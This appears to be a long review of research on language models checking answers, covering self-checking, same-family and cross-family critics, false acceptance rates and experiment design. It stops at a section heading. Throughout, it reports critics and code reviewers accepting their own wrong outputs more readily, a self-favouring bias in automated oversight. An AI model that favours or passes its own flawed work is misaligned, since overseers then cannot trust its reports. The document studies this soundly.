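The main study covers self-checking, same-family checking and cross-family checking with open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It also appears under the title *Beyond Solving*, which is the same study, not a replication.

| Models | Post-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 4 | 0 |
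| Total | 21 | 16 |

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models. To compare the three pairings, they used the 21 post-trained models as both generators and critics. They added the 12 Qwen base models for a separate comparison of models before and after post-training, but left out the four Llama base models because those models performed so poorly.

The models answered questions from nine sets. Three were synthetic, with 1,000 problems each: small logic formulas to satisfy (3SAT), Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and products of 4 × 4 matrices. The others were GSM8K, competition problems from AIME (an American mathematics contest), commonsense questions, science questions from GPQA, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A critic saw the question and the answer, reasoned step by step, and gave a verdict. The prompt told the critic to act as a teacher marking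 a student's work, so a model checking its own answer wasn't told that it had written it.

For each critic, the researchers averaged the results over all generators in each of the three pairings. Self-checking produced the smallest gains and cross-family checking the largest. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own answers, but they improved other families' answers more. They also accepted wrong answers more often from themselves and from other models in their family, and slightly less often from other families. The study charts the gains but doesn't tabulate them, so its evidence is mainly about how they rank.

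The difference was clearest for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so checking again adds little. They searched the outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. The search is crude, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but a difference that large probably reflects a real change in how the models work.

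### How the choice of generators affects the result

A buyer usually has one generator and must choose among critics, but the averages in this study hold the critic fixed and vary the generator. A strong critic checking its own output is judging a strong generator, while the other families it checks include many weaker ones. Weaker generators leave more errors to remove, so the critic can produce a larger gain on other families' output even if it treats every family the same.

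An invented example shows how much this can matter. A strong model answers 90% of questions correctly and, as a critic, has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.225. A weak model from another family answers 40% correctly and, as a critic, has *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.60. Each critic's rates are the same whichever model wrote the answer, so the example has no family effect.

| Critic | Generator | Accuracy before | Accepted accuracy | Gain in points |
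|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong (itself) | 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| Weak | Weak (itself) | 40% | 45.5% | 5.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 40% | 72.7% | 32.7 |
| Weak | Strong | 90% | 91.8% | 1.8 |

The average gain is 6.4 points for self-checking and 17.3 for cross-family checking. The strong model also looks like a much better critic of the other family than of itself, as in Lu and colleagues' results. Same-family checking would tend to fall in between, because models within a family differ in strength, but usually less than models across the whole collection.

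Headroom, the room left for improvement, can't explain the false acceptance rates, because those are measured only on wrong answers. But as a model gets better at solving problems, the wrong answers it judges in self-checking come from a stronger generator, while the generators in the cross-family average stay nearly the same. A rising false acceptance rate in self-checking and a slightly falling one in cross-family checking are therefore what we would expect if stronger generators' errors were simply harder to spot.

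Among the DeepSeek models, larger critics often accepted more of their siblings' wrong answers, which doesn't fit that explanation so well. This comparison excludes self-checking, so the largest critic judges only smaller siblings, whose errors should be easier to catch. Something else must have raised the acceptance rate, perhaps a bias towards familiar reasoning or a general tendency of larger DeepSeek models to accept answers. There are only four of these models, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

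Lu and colleagues compared averages over different generators. Their data could still separate these explanations, because every post-trained model judged answers from all 21 models.

### Why strong generators' errors get through

*Variation in Verification* gives the best evidence that the generator's strength matters. Its 15 models judged their own and each other's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. To measure how often critics reject wrong answers, the researchers kept only the questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. They then drew one wrong answer per question from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Otherwise, a strong generator would be judged mainly on its failures on hard questions, and a weak one on failures of all kinds.

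Nearly all the critics rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger, in all three subjects. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Alibaba developed both the critic and the stronger generator in that example, so shared training may account for some of the rise, but it can't account for the same trend among critics from Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI.

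By contrast, the rate at which critics accepted right answers was mostly above 70% and depended more on the question than on the generator. The rate was higher on easy questions, probably because many critics solve the problem themselves and compare the result.

These two patterns explain why gains were largest for generators of weak to medium ability. On fairly easy mathematics problems, a GPT-4o critic reduced the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B, neither GPT-4o nor the small Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. On language reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker critic from the generator's own family, caught a larger share of Qwen2.5-72B's errors than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more of the right answers.

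The benefit of a more able critic depends on how hard the questions are. On questions of medium difficulty, a critic's balanced accuracy (the average of *t* and 1 − *f*) rose almost linearly with its problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 0.65, and on hard questions in the other subjects it hardly rose at all. A team that pays for a stronger critic from another family may gain little if most of its generator's remaining failures are on problems that neither model can solve.

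### When solutions look alike

Lu and colleagues also tested similarity without relying on family names. They took three models from each post-trained family, 12 in total, and converted each solution into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meaning. For each of the 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs, they averaged the similarity of the two models' solutions to the same problems.

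Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. In cross-family pairs, gains also fell as similarity rose. This could again reflect the generator's strength. If the stronger models in the set all write similar, orderly solutions, pairs with more similar solutions would also tend to have generators that make subtler errors.

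A stricter check in the study's appendix measures similarity as the average log-probability per token that the critic assigns to the generator's text. Some generators write text to which any model assigns high probability, so the researchers subtracted each generator's average across all critics. The comparison is then mainly between critics of the same generator, which removes most differences between generators, including their headroom and how subtle their errors are.

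| Change per unit of adjusted log-probability | Same-family pairs | Cross-family pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | +0.238 | +0.459 |
| Verifier gain | +0.043 | −0.183 |

For cross-family pairs, a rise of 0.1 in the adjusted log-probability goes with a false acceptance rate about 4.6 points higher and a gain about 1.8 points lower. This is the study's best support for choosing a critic unlike the generator. For same-family pairs, Lu and colleagues describe the gain as falling when the adjusted log-probability rises, but their slope is slightly positive.

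The adjustment doesn't remove differences between critics, so a critic that assigns high probability to most text and also accepts most answers would produce the same pattern. The 108 pairs also aren't independent observations, because each model appears in 18 of them. Neither measure of similarity can distinguish solutions that look alike because they use the same format from those that look alike because they make the same mistake.

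### Cross-family pairs with shared weights

All four DeepSeek models in the study are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which start from Qwen weights. The study counts pairing a DeepSeek critic with a Qwen generator as cross-family. It also counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from one developer, as different families.

The 21 post-trained models form 324 cross-family pairings, counting each pair twice so that each model serves once as generator and once as critic. These choices affect 188 of the pairings (58%), in which both models come from Alibaba or start from its weights. The same is true of 54 of the 108 cross-family pairs in the similarity analysis. The only post-trained models not built on Alibaba's weights are the four from Meta's Llama 3 family.

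If shared weights make critics lenient, these pairs would have lowered the average cross-family gain, and a critic with unrelated weights might do better than that average suggests. But the gain might also come mostly from differences in ability rather than lineage. Comparing the Llama–Qwen pairs with the Qwen–DeepSeek pairs would help decide between these explanations. The reported average includes every critic with a different family label, and many of those critics are closely related to the generator.

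### What post-training changes

Counting base and post-trained versions as separate families affects Lu and colleagues' analysis of post-training, but not the main comparison, which has no base models. The post-training analysis compared the Qwen base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training increased false acceptance and reduced gains in self-checking. It increased gains in cross-family checking for both Qwen generations, especially Qwen3.

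The self-checking result is partly to be expected, because post-training made the model a better generator. It raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The critic then has fewer errors to remove, and those errors are probably subtler, so the gain from self-checking can fall even if the model has become a better critic.

The cross-family result has a different problem, because the set of generators changes along with the critic. For a Qwen3 base critic, the six post-trained Qwen3 models count as another family. Once the critic is post-trained, those six count as its own family and drop out of the cross-family average, and the five much weaker base models replace them. About a sixth of the generators are therefore swapped for ones that are easier to check. This can't explain the whole improvement, since most of the generators stay the same, but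 it inflates the improvement by an unknown amount. Showing both versions of the critic the same wrong answers would remove the problem.

### Which tasks gained most

In all three pairings, gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on recall. Across the nine tasks, gains from both same-family and cross-family critics were also larger where generators were more accurate. Because headroom shrinks as accuracy rises, this is evidence against headroom as the main reason gains differed between tasks. Critics apparently performed enough better on the easier tasks to make up for having fewer errors to catch.

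AIME was an exception, with large gains even though its problems are hard. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had seen similar problems during post-training. Their AIME set goes back to 1983, and a critic that remembers an answer can reject a wrong one without following the solution. The same gain may not appear on new problems of similar difficulty.

### Tests with newer models

The models in these two studies are now well behind the strongest available. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, on 86 AIME problems. Each model wrote eight answers per problem and then tried to choose the best. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%. Its choices recovered 36% of the possible improvement over picking at random, and Gemini's recovered 43%.

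Accuracy rose by 3.5 points when a stronger model from another family made the choice instead of the model itself, and fell by 2.3 points when a weaker one did. With 86 problems, that is three more correct answers in the first case and two fewer in the second. Even if the three extra correct answers were the only outcomes that changed, chance alone would move all three in the same direction a quarter of the time. These results fit the evidence that a critic needs to be at least as able as the generator, but the differences are far too small to establish that. They also can't isolate the effect of the critic's family, because its ability changed at the same time.

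*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports larger effects from combining different models. It compares two ways of choosing among answers to the same problem. In self-consistency, one model answers several times and the most common answer wins. In cross-model consensus, agreement among a panel of other models determines the choice. On the 2024 AIME problems, consensus beat self-consistency by 6.6 points with four answers to choose from, 13.3 with eight and 20.0 with twelve. There were only 30 problems, so the advantage grew from two problems to six.

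The panel chose a right answer on that test whenever the set contained one, so it captured all of the achievable improvement. A single model judging the answers captured almost none on any of the five benchmarks, and sometimes did worse than having no judge. Single-model judging did much better in Jain's results, where models recovered over a third of the improvement, so the outcome depends on the model and the procedure. On GSM8K, where the set contained a right answer 97.9% of the time, consensus had no clear advantage.

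These figures support using several models, but a panel can succeed because its members are good at mathematics. Models that can solve a problem themselves will recognise the right answer whether or not they share the generator's training. Testing whether the change of family helped would require an equally able panel from the generator's own family. The figures also compare a panel with one model's vote, so they are weaker evidence about replacing one critic with another.

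### Code review by the same model and by others

A model can be quite good at finding faults in its own code when asked to look for a specific kind. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that checks logical statements, to prove that code written by several models contained security vulnerabilities. The researchers then asked each model to review its own vulnerable code for security. The models identified 70 of 89 vulnerable programs (78.7%), a false acceptance rate of 21.3%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 31%.

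So the models hadn't applied their security knowledge while writing the code, and a second prompt elicited most of it. Any test of a cross-family reviewer should therefore give the self-reviewer the same focused instructions. But all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a reviewer that called every program unsafe would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how often the models would reject safe code, which one needs to know to calculate a verifier gain.

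Public records of real code reviews are plentiful but don't identify the models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected proposed code changes written by one AI product and reviewed by the same product or another. Two products may use the same model, and one product may use several, so same-product and cross-product reviews don't correspond to same-model and cross-model reviews. Much of the paper's comment analysis also uses categories supplied by CodeRabbit, one of the reviewing products, and nobody has validated those categories as measures of whether a comment is right. Such data can show how people combine tools, but not which reviewer catches more of a generator's errors.

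Controlled tests with recent commercial models avoid the attribution problem, but their designs limit what they can show about model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work written, according to the run logs, by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reviewed the work in several ways, including within the original session. The outside reviewers were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. They differ in strength, which helps show whether ability matters. But with only one generator, a difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 could mean that one is the better reviewer of any code. GPT-5.4 also worked in a different environment, through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

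The main results in that study include only completed reviews, while an appendix gives results with failed calls counted as zero. The second calculation also matters to a buyer, because a cross-vendor reviewer provides no check when it fails to respond.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has a more balanced design. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs, and each reviewed both its own drafts and the other's. Testing every pairing makes it possible to tell whether a reviewer is better overall or helps mainly when the other model wrote the draft. The reviewer saw the task and the draft but couldn't run the code or see any tests.

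The reviewer, however, had to return a finished program, either the original draft or a corrected version. This is close to how many people use a second coding model, but it measures repair as well as criticism. A reviewer could miss the bug, write its own solution and still return a correct program. It could also find the bug and fail to fix it. Measuring false acceptance would require recording how often each reviewer returned a wrong draft unchanged.

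## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of family

Most comparisons of critics change several things at once, such as the critic's ability, its instructions and the generator whose work it judges. An experiment that isolates the effect of family first keeps the errors the same for every critic. The experimenter chooses questions with a reliable answer key, runs each generator on all of them once, and grades and stores the outputs. Every critic then judges every stored output, right or wrong, with the same prompt, in a fresh context and with no sign of which model wrote it.

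In Jin and colleagues' test of self-checking, each of six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had given, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Because every critic judged the same errors, none could look better by getting easier ones. Critics still differ in how readily they accept any answer, and generators differ in how subtle their errors are, but the experimenter can subtract both differences when every critic judges errors from every generator.

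### Two generators and two critics

Suppose families A and B each supply a generator and a separate model as critic, so that no model judges its own output. The false acceptance rates are:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by generator A | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Errors by generator B | 0.40 | 0.30 |

False acceptance would fall by 20 points if a team using generator A replaced critic A with critic B. At least part of that drop must come from critic B being stricter regardless of family, because it also accepts fewer of generator B's errors than critic A does, even though generator B is from its own family. The team would therefore overestimate the effect of changing families if it attributed all 20 points to that change.

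Assume that each rate is the sum of a baseline, an amount for how subtle the generator's errors are, an amount for how lenient the critic is, and an extra amount *s* that applies only when the two share a family. Let *L* be critic A's leniency minus critic B's. The generator's amount cancels within each row:

errors by A: 0.50 − 0.30 = *L* + *s* = 0.20

errors by B: 0.40 − 0.30 = *L* − *s* = 0.10

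Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives the same-family effect:

*s* = (0.50 + 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.40)/2 = 0.05

So the change of family accounts for 5 of the 20 points, and critic B's strictness accounts for the other 15.

This calculation assumes that *s* is the same for both families and that the gap in leniency is the same for both generators' errors. Four rates can't test those assumptions, because the model already has four unknowns. If *s* differs between the families, the 5 points are an average, and the actual effects could be 10 points for A and zero for B. Adding a generator from a third, unrelated family would help to separate the two effects. If critic A accepts 42% of that generator's errors and critic B accepts 27%, the leniency gap is 15 points and each family's effect is 5. If the gap is only 10 points, A's effect is 10 and B's is zero.

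The result also depends on whether the effect is calculated in percentage points or log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of acceptance). In the example, both give a positive effect. But if the rates were 0.50 and 0.30 in the first row and 0.25 and 0.05 in the second, the effect would be zero in percentage points, while in log-odds, sharing a family would appear to cut the odds of acceptance by about 40%. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the data and report the raw rates so that readers can try the other scale.

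*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) addressed a similar problem in pairwise judging. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families chose between answers written by models from the same four families, in 9,312 judgments. The obvious measure of bias, how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly tracked which family wrote better answers (correlation 0.95). By that measure, Qwen's bias was 16.0 points and Yi's was −0.4. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same candidate family, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and the average over the four families was 6.7.

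Their correction is enough for pairwise choices, because each judge gives the same total support. But a critic that accepts or rejects single answers can be lenient with all of them, so applying the same comparison to false acceptance rates would give the naive 20 points in the example above.

### Comparing critics at the same true acceptance rate

A critic may have a low false acceptance rate only because it rejects a lot of programs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models review programs that the same ten had written. Each model contributed 109 wrong programs, each matched with a correct program it had written for the same request. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong programs, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones, compared with 2% for Opus. Neither could tell wrong programs from correct ones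 much better than chance.

The same data show why a family comparison needs right outputs as well as wrong ones. The three GPT reviewers each accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37–52% of other authors', an increase of 30 to 36 points. They also rejected 14–34% of their own correct programs, compared with 45–61% of other authors', a decrease of 27 to 31 points. Most of the difference in false acceptance was therefore a general leniency towards their own work, rather than a blind spot for their own errors.

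Jin and colleagues found a milder version of this in a follow-up test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, after adjustment, their models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7.1-point gap (plausible range 2.2 to 12.0) is evidence of a weakness specific to errors. The gap varied widely between models, from +26 points for Gemma 4 to −7 for Phi-4, and the plausible range included zero for three of the six.

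To compare critics at the same true acceptance rate *t*, the experimenter can ask each critic for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict. The experimenter then finds the cut-off at which each critic accepts, say, 90% of the correct outputs, and measures its false acceptance rate *f* at that cut-off. The cut-offs and the final rates should come from different sets of questions, so that the cut-offs don't fit chance features of one sample. If a critic gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the experimenter can run it several times on each output and use the share of acceptances as its score.

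An experiment can use one cut-off per critic or a separate one for each generator. With one cut-off, a critic that is lenient towards its own family will pass more of that family's outputs, both right and wrong, and *f* will include this leniency. Separate cut-offs remove the leniency, so *f* is higher for the critic's own family only if the critic is worse at separating that family's right outputs from its wrong ones. Because a buyer can tune a critic to one generator, separate cut-offs are the better guide to what a change of family would gain. A single cut-off shows what happens if the buyer uses the critic untuned.

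The experiment still needs to pair every critic with every generator when *t* is equal. A more capable critic will accept fewer wrong outputs from every generator, and these pairings separate the effect of capability from the effect of family.

### More than two families

With three or more families, a regression can do the same subtraction. Jin and colleagues fitted a mixed logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of acceptance from fixed terms for the critic, the generator and the dataset, and random terms that allow for verdicts on the same question or the same answer being alike. They added a term for each critic that applies only when the critic wrote the answer. To study families, one can extend this to

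log-odds of acceptance = critic + generator + same model + sibling + question + output + (question × critic) + (generator × critic)

"Same model" applies when the critic wrote the output, and "sibling" applies when another model from the critic's family did. The last four terms are random effects. The question-by-critic term allows a particular question to be harder for one critic than for others, whichever model answers it. The generator-by-critic term allows some pairs to share more errors than others for reasons unrelated to family. Without it, the regression may treat 10,000 verdicts from only four pairs as strong evidence about families in general.

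Keeping "same model" and "sibling" apart matters because the two effects may be very different. According to Cuadron and Gupta, each of the three GPT reviewers was strict with every author except itself. Those other authors included the other two GPT models, so each reviewer seems to have been lenient only with its own work, not with its family's. A study that pooled self-checking with same-family checking would probably have reported a large family effect from these data.

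An average effect can also hide opposite effects in different families. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to compare language-model judges' scores with human scores, controlling separately for each judge's preference for length. It found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama models marked their own outputs down for faithfulness. It's therefore worth estimating an effect for each family as well as the average. This requires at least three families with one generator and one critic each, and that minimum leaves only one spare comparison for checking the additive assumption.

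The experiment should include at least two generators and two critics from each family. With only one of each, a result attributed to the Qwen family may reflect a quirk of one Qwen model.

### Which critics to compare

The crossed design measures how much of a gain comes from model family. A buyer also needs to know whether a cheaper option would give the same gain, which requires testing several critics on the same generator.

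| Critic for generator A's outputs | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | That the gain comes from removing the earlier conversation |
| The same model, run several times at the cost of the other-family critic | That the gain comes from more computation or a second look |
| A model of another size from A's family | That the effect applies only when a model judges its own output |
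| An equally able model from another family | That the gain comes from a better critic |
| A stronger model from another family | That family matters more than ability |

The experiment should match critics on how well they judge outputs from a third family. Accuracy at solving the questions is a poor substitute, since strong solvers can be weak critics. Matching on generator A's own errors would be worse. If critic A accepts more of those errors because it shares them, it would be matched with a weaker critic B, and the same-family effect would disappear from the comparison.

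*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared pairs of reviews of work by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 42.7%, a difference of 14 percentage points (plausible range 7 to 22). Both pairs had two reviews, so a second look can't be the whole explanation, but GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer.

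The study therefore also tested two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work with no failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The advantage shrank to 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of −2 to 10, so much of the original gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. The study matched the number of reviews but not the computation they used.

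### How much a fresh context contributes

If a new conversation with the same model provides most of the independence, a buyer has little reason to add a model from a second developer. Brilliant (2026) argues in the preprint *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* that context is a large part of the problem. A model that reviews its work in the original conversation still has the instructions and reasoning that led to any error, and tends to continue in the same direction. A fresh instance of the same model sees only the result, so Brilliant suggests that it can be a fairly independent critic at no extra cost.

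The preprint's mathematical part leads to the same conclusion as Han's ratio *t*/*f*. If a critic passes 99% of wrong answers, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by at most about 1.01. Repeating the check doesn't help if every repeat has the same blind spot. This applies to any critic with a high false acceptance rate, whatever the cause. The claim that a fresh context lowers that rate is empirical, and Brilliant says the observations behind it were not controlled experiments.

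Brilliant also cites experiments by Tsui on 14 models. On average, the models failed 64.5% of the time to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. Adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning reduced this failure rate by 89.3%. The weights didn't change, so context clearly has some effect. But Brilliant concedes that a fresh context doesn't remove errors that come from the weights or training data, and recommends combining it with a different model or tools.

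*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea more directly, with the same 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece of work once or twice in the original session, or in a fresh session that contained only the work. Each result is an F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Average F1 |
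|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session (*p* = 0.004), but it did not clearly beat a first review there (*p* = 0.26). The results also varied a lot between runs. In one run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the first review in the original session scored 25.7%. In the next, the fresh session scored 25.0% and the first review scored 28.6%.

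These results are weak evidence either for or against Brilliant's argument, because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after writing the originals. The original conversation therefore probably didn't contain any reasoning that led to the errors, and such reasoning is the main thing a fresh context is supposed to remove. A better test would use errors that the model made on its own.

Two other studies did use such errors, and their results show that a fresh context doesn't make a critic fully independent. Jin and colleagues gave every critic a fresh context and hid the author's name, but all six models still favoured their own wrong answers. Cuadron and Gupta ran each review in a fresh environment and removed identifying details from the code's history, but the GPT reviewers were still far more lenient with their own programs. Neither study tested critics that kept the original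 conversation, so we can't tell from them how much the fresh context helped.

An experiment can separate the effect of family from the effect of a fresh context by varying the model and the context independently. Each critic, from the same family or another, reviews the work once with the generator's full conversation pasted in and once without it. If removing the conversation helps both kinds of critic equally, the benefit doesn't depend on family. If it helps the generator's own model much more, a fresh context replaces some of the independence that people hope to get from another family. Song's studies lack this comparison because the critics from other developers never saw the generation conversation.

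### How many wrong outputs the test needs

The precision of a false acceptance rate depends on the number of wrong outputs, because right ones don't enter it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between *f*₁ and *f*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)]/(*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

wrong outputs. A generator that is right 80% of the time produces one wrong output for every five questions.

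| Difference to detect | Wrong outputs per arm | Questions at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 against 0.35 | About 370 | About 1,850 |
| 0.45 against 0.40 | About 1,530 | About 7,650 |

These numbers apply when the two critics' verdicts are uncorrelated. In the crossed design, both critics judge the same outputs, so one set of questions serves both arms. The critics' verdicts will usually be correlated because some errors are easy for any critic to spot. With a correlation of 0.5, the required numbers fall by about half, to 190 and 770.

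The same-family effect combines four rates, so it needs its own sample-size calculation. Detecting the 5-point effect in the two-by-two example requires about 710 wrong outputs per generator if the critics' verdicts are uncorrelated, or 360 if their correlation is 0.5. A generator with 80% accuracy would have to answer about 3,600 or 1,800 questions to produce that many. The 109 wrong programs per author in Cuadron and Gupta's study are enough to detect a 30-point difference but not a 5-point family effect, because even a single rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

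Harder questions would produce errors more often, but these may not be the errors the generator makes in normal use. Sampling several answers to each question is another easy way to get more errors, but those errors are often alike. If each question contributes four wrong outputs, and the verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.5, 400 outputs carry about as much information as 160 from separate questions.

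The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole questions, each with all its outputs and all the critics' verdicts on them. Each resample contains as many questions as the original sample, drawn at random with replacement. One recalculates the same-family effect for each of about 2,000 resamples and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Awuni and colleagues resampled prompts in this way. Cuadron and Gupta resampled whole software projects, because tasks from one project resemble each other.

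This procedure accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. Generalising to other models also requires estimating how much the effect varies between pairs of models, and with four or five families the result will be uncertain however many questions there are.

Critics also vary from run to run. In Song's data, three sets of fresh-session reviews of the same work found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. Comparing critics on one run each could easily rank them in the wrong order, so each critic should judge the outputs at least three times.

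### Fixing the analysis and reporting the result

The experimenter should write down the analysis plan before looking at the results. It should name the models, the target true acceptance rate, the main outcome, the number of wrong outputs and the rules for excluding data. Awuni and colleagues split their 200 prompts at the start, using 134 to explore and keeping 66 to confirm what they found. Before calculating any bias, they also set criteria for dropping a model, and they excluded Falcon 40B because 88.5% of its judgments were ties.

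Song's correction shows how much one exclusion can matter. Song dropped one run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, which made it impossible to confirm that they were the model's own. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review statistically significant (*p* = 0.043 instead of 0.26). The exclusion was reasonable, but readers can judge it only because Song published both results.

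The questions should be newer than every model's training data or come from a private set, so that no critic can rely on a remembered answer. Memorisation is most harmful when it differs between families. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce, almost word for word, 14–19% of the code changes sampled from the projects in their benchmark. The models didn't complete noticeably more tasks from the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 points, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

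A short table can report the main results. This one uses the rates from the earlier example, with 370 wrong outputs per generator, 80% generator accuracy, and cut-offs that give every pair a true acceptance rate of 0.90.

| Generator | Critic | *f* | Plausible range | Verifier gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.50 | 0.45–0.55 | 7.8 |
| A | B | 0.30 | 0.25–0.35 | 12.3 |
| B | A | 0.40 | 0.35–0.45 | 10.0 |
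| B | B | 0.30 | 0.25–0.35 | 12.3 |

The same-family effect is 5 points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 8.4 if the critics' verdicts correlate at 0.5. Since true acceptance is equal here, the other 15 points of the gain for generator A come from critic B being better at spotting errors, not from it being stricter. A full report would add rows for the fresh-context and repeated-review critics, and columns for the cost per output and the share of calls that failed.

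Several mistakes can invalidate the whole comparison, even with a large sample:

- The critics judge different generators' outputs, or the "other" family shares weights with the generator's, as happened in the averages that Lu and colleagues reported.
- The answer key is wrong. A critic that accepts a right answer then appears to have accepted an error, and this penalises the ablest critics most. People should check a sample of the "wrong" outputs that every critic accepted.
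- A language model supplies the answer key. *Play Favorites* warns that replacing human scores with a model's scores can make the measurement circular, and the risk is greatest if that model is related to one of the critics.
- The scoring program treats the critics differently. In the first run of Song's data, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the program looked for matching words in a Korean answer key and may have missed correct findings.
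- Failed calls disappear from the data. Eight of the 14 failed sessions in *When Does a Second Model Help?* came from one condition with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so leaving them out improves that critic's score more than the others'.
- The critics react to writing style, so that a taste for familiar wording passes for a shared blind spot.

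## Telling different errors from different writing style

Suppose a Llama model gives the wrong year for a treaty and a Llama critic accepts the answer. The critic may have learned the same wrong year, or it may have learned the right year but accepted the answer because the explanation resembles its own writing. The wording would probably be less familiar to a critic from another family, but that critic may also have learned the wrong year if it appears on many websites. Changing the critic's family can therefore remove a bias towards familiar text without removing a shared factual error.

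The two causes need different remedies. If wording is the problem, rewriting the generator's output before the critic reads it might help as much as a new critic and cost less. If both models have learned the same false claim, the critic needs different knowledge, or a source or test to check the claim against. The critic may also be guessing because the question is too hard for it. It would then accept another model's wrong answer just as often, and neither remedy would help much.

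### Evidence that judges favour familiar text

Most of this research uses judges that choose the better of two answers, so it measures preference rather than the false acceptance rate *f*. An early explanation for why models prefer their own text was that they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models on different tasks and then had them judge summaries. The better a model had become at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

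Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, which is that judges favour text they find predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive word likely. Judges gave low-perplexity texts higher ratings than people did, regardless of who had written them. If predictability is the whole explanation, a judge would also favour a sibling model's answers when they were as predictable to it as its own.

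Later results suggest that predictability is only part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

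*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference within the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. The judges still favoured their own outputs, with a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. The grouping is coarse, so a judge's own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others in the same quarter. On the coding problems, self-preference was much stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own (1.88). But a judge may also identify an output as its own because it agrees with the answer, so this result doesn't prove that style is the cause.

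The family bias that Awuni and colleagues found could come from a shared style or from shared beliefs. It can't come from judges recognizing their own text, because no judge in the panel was given its own output.

### Separating bias from real quality

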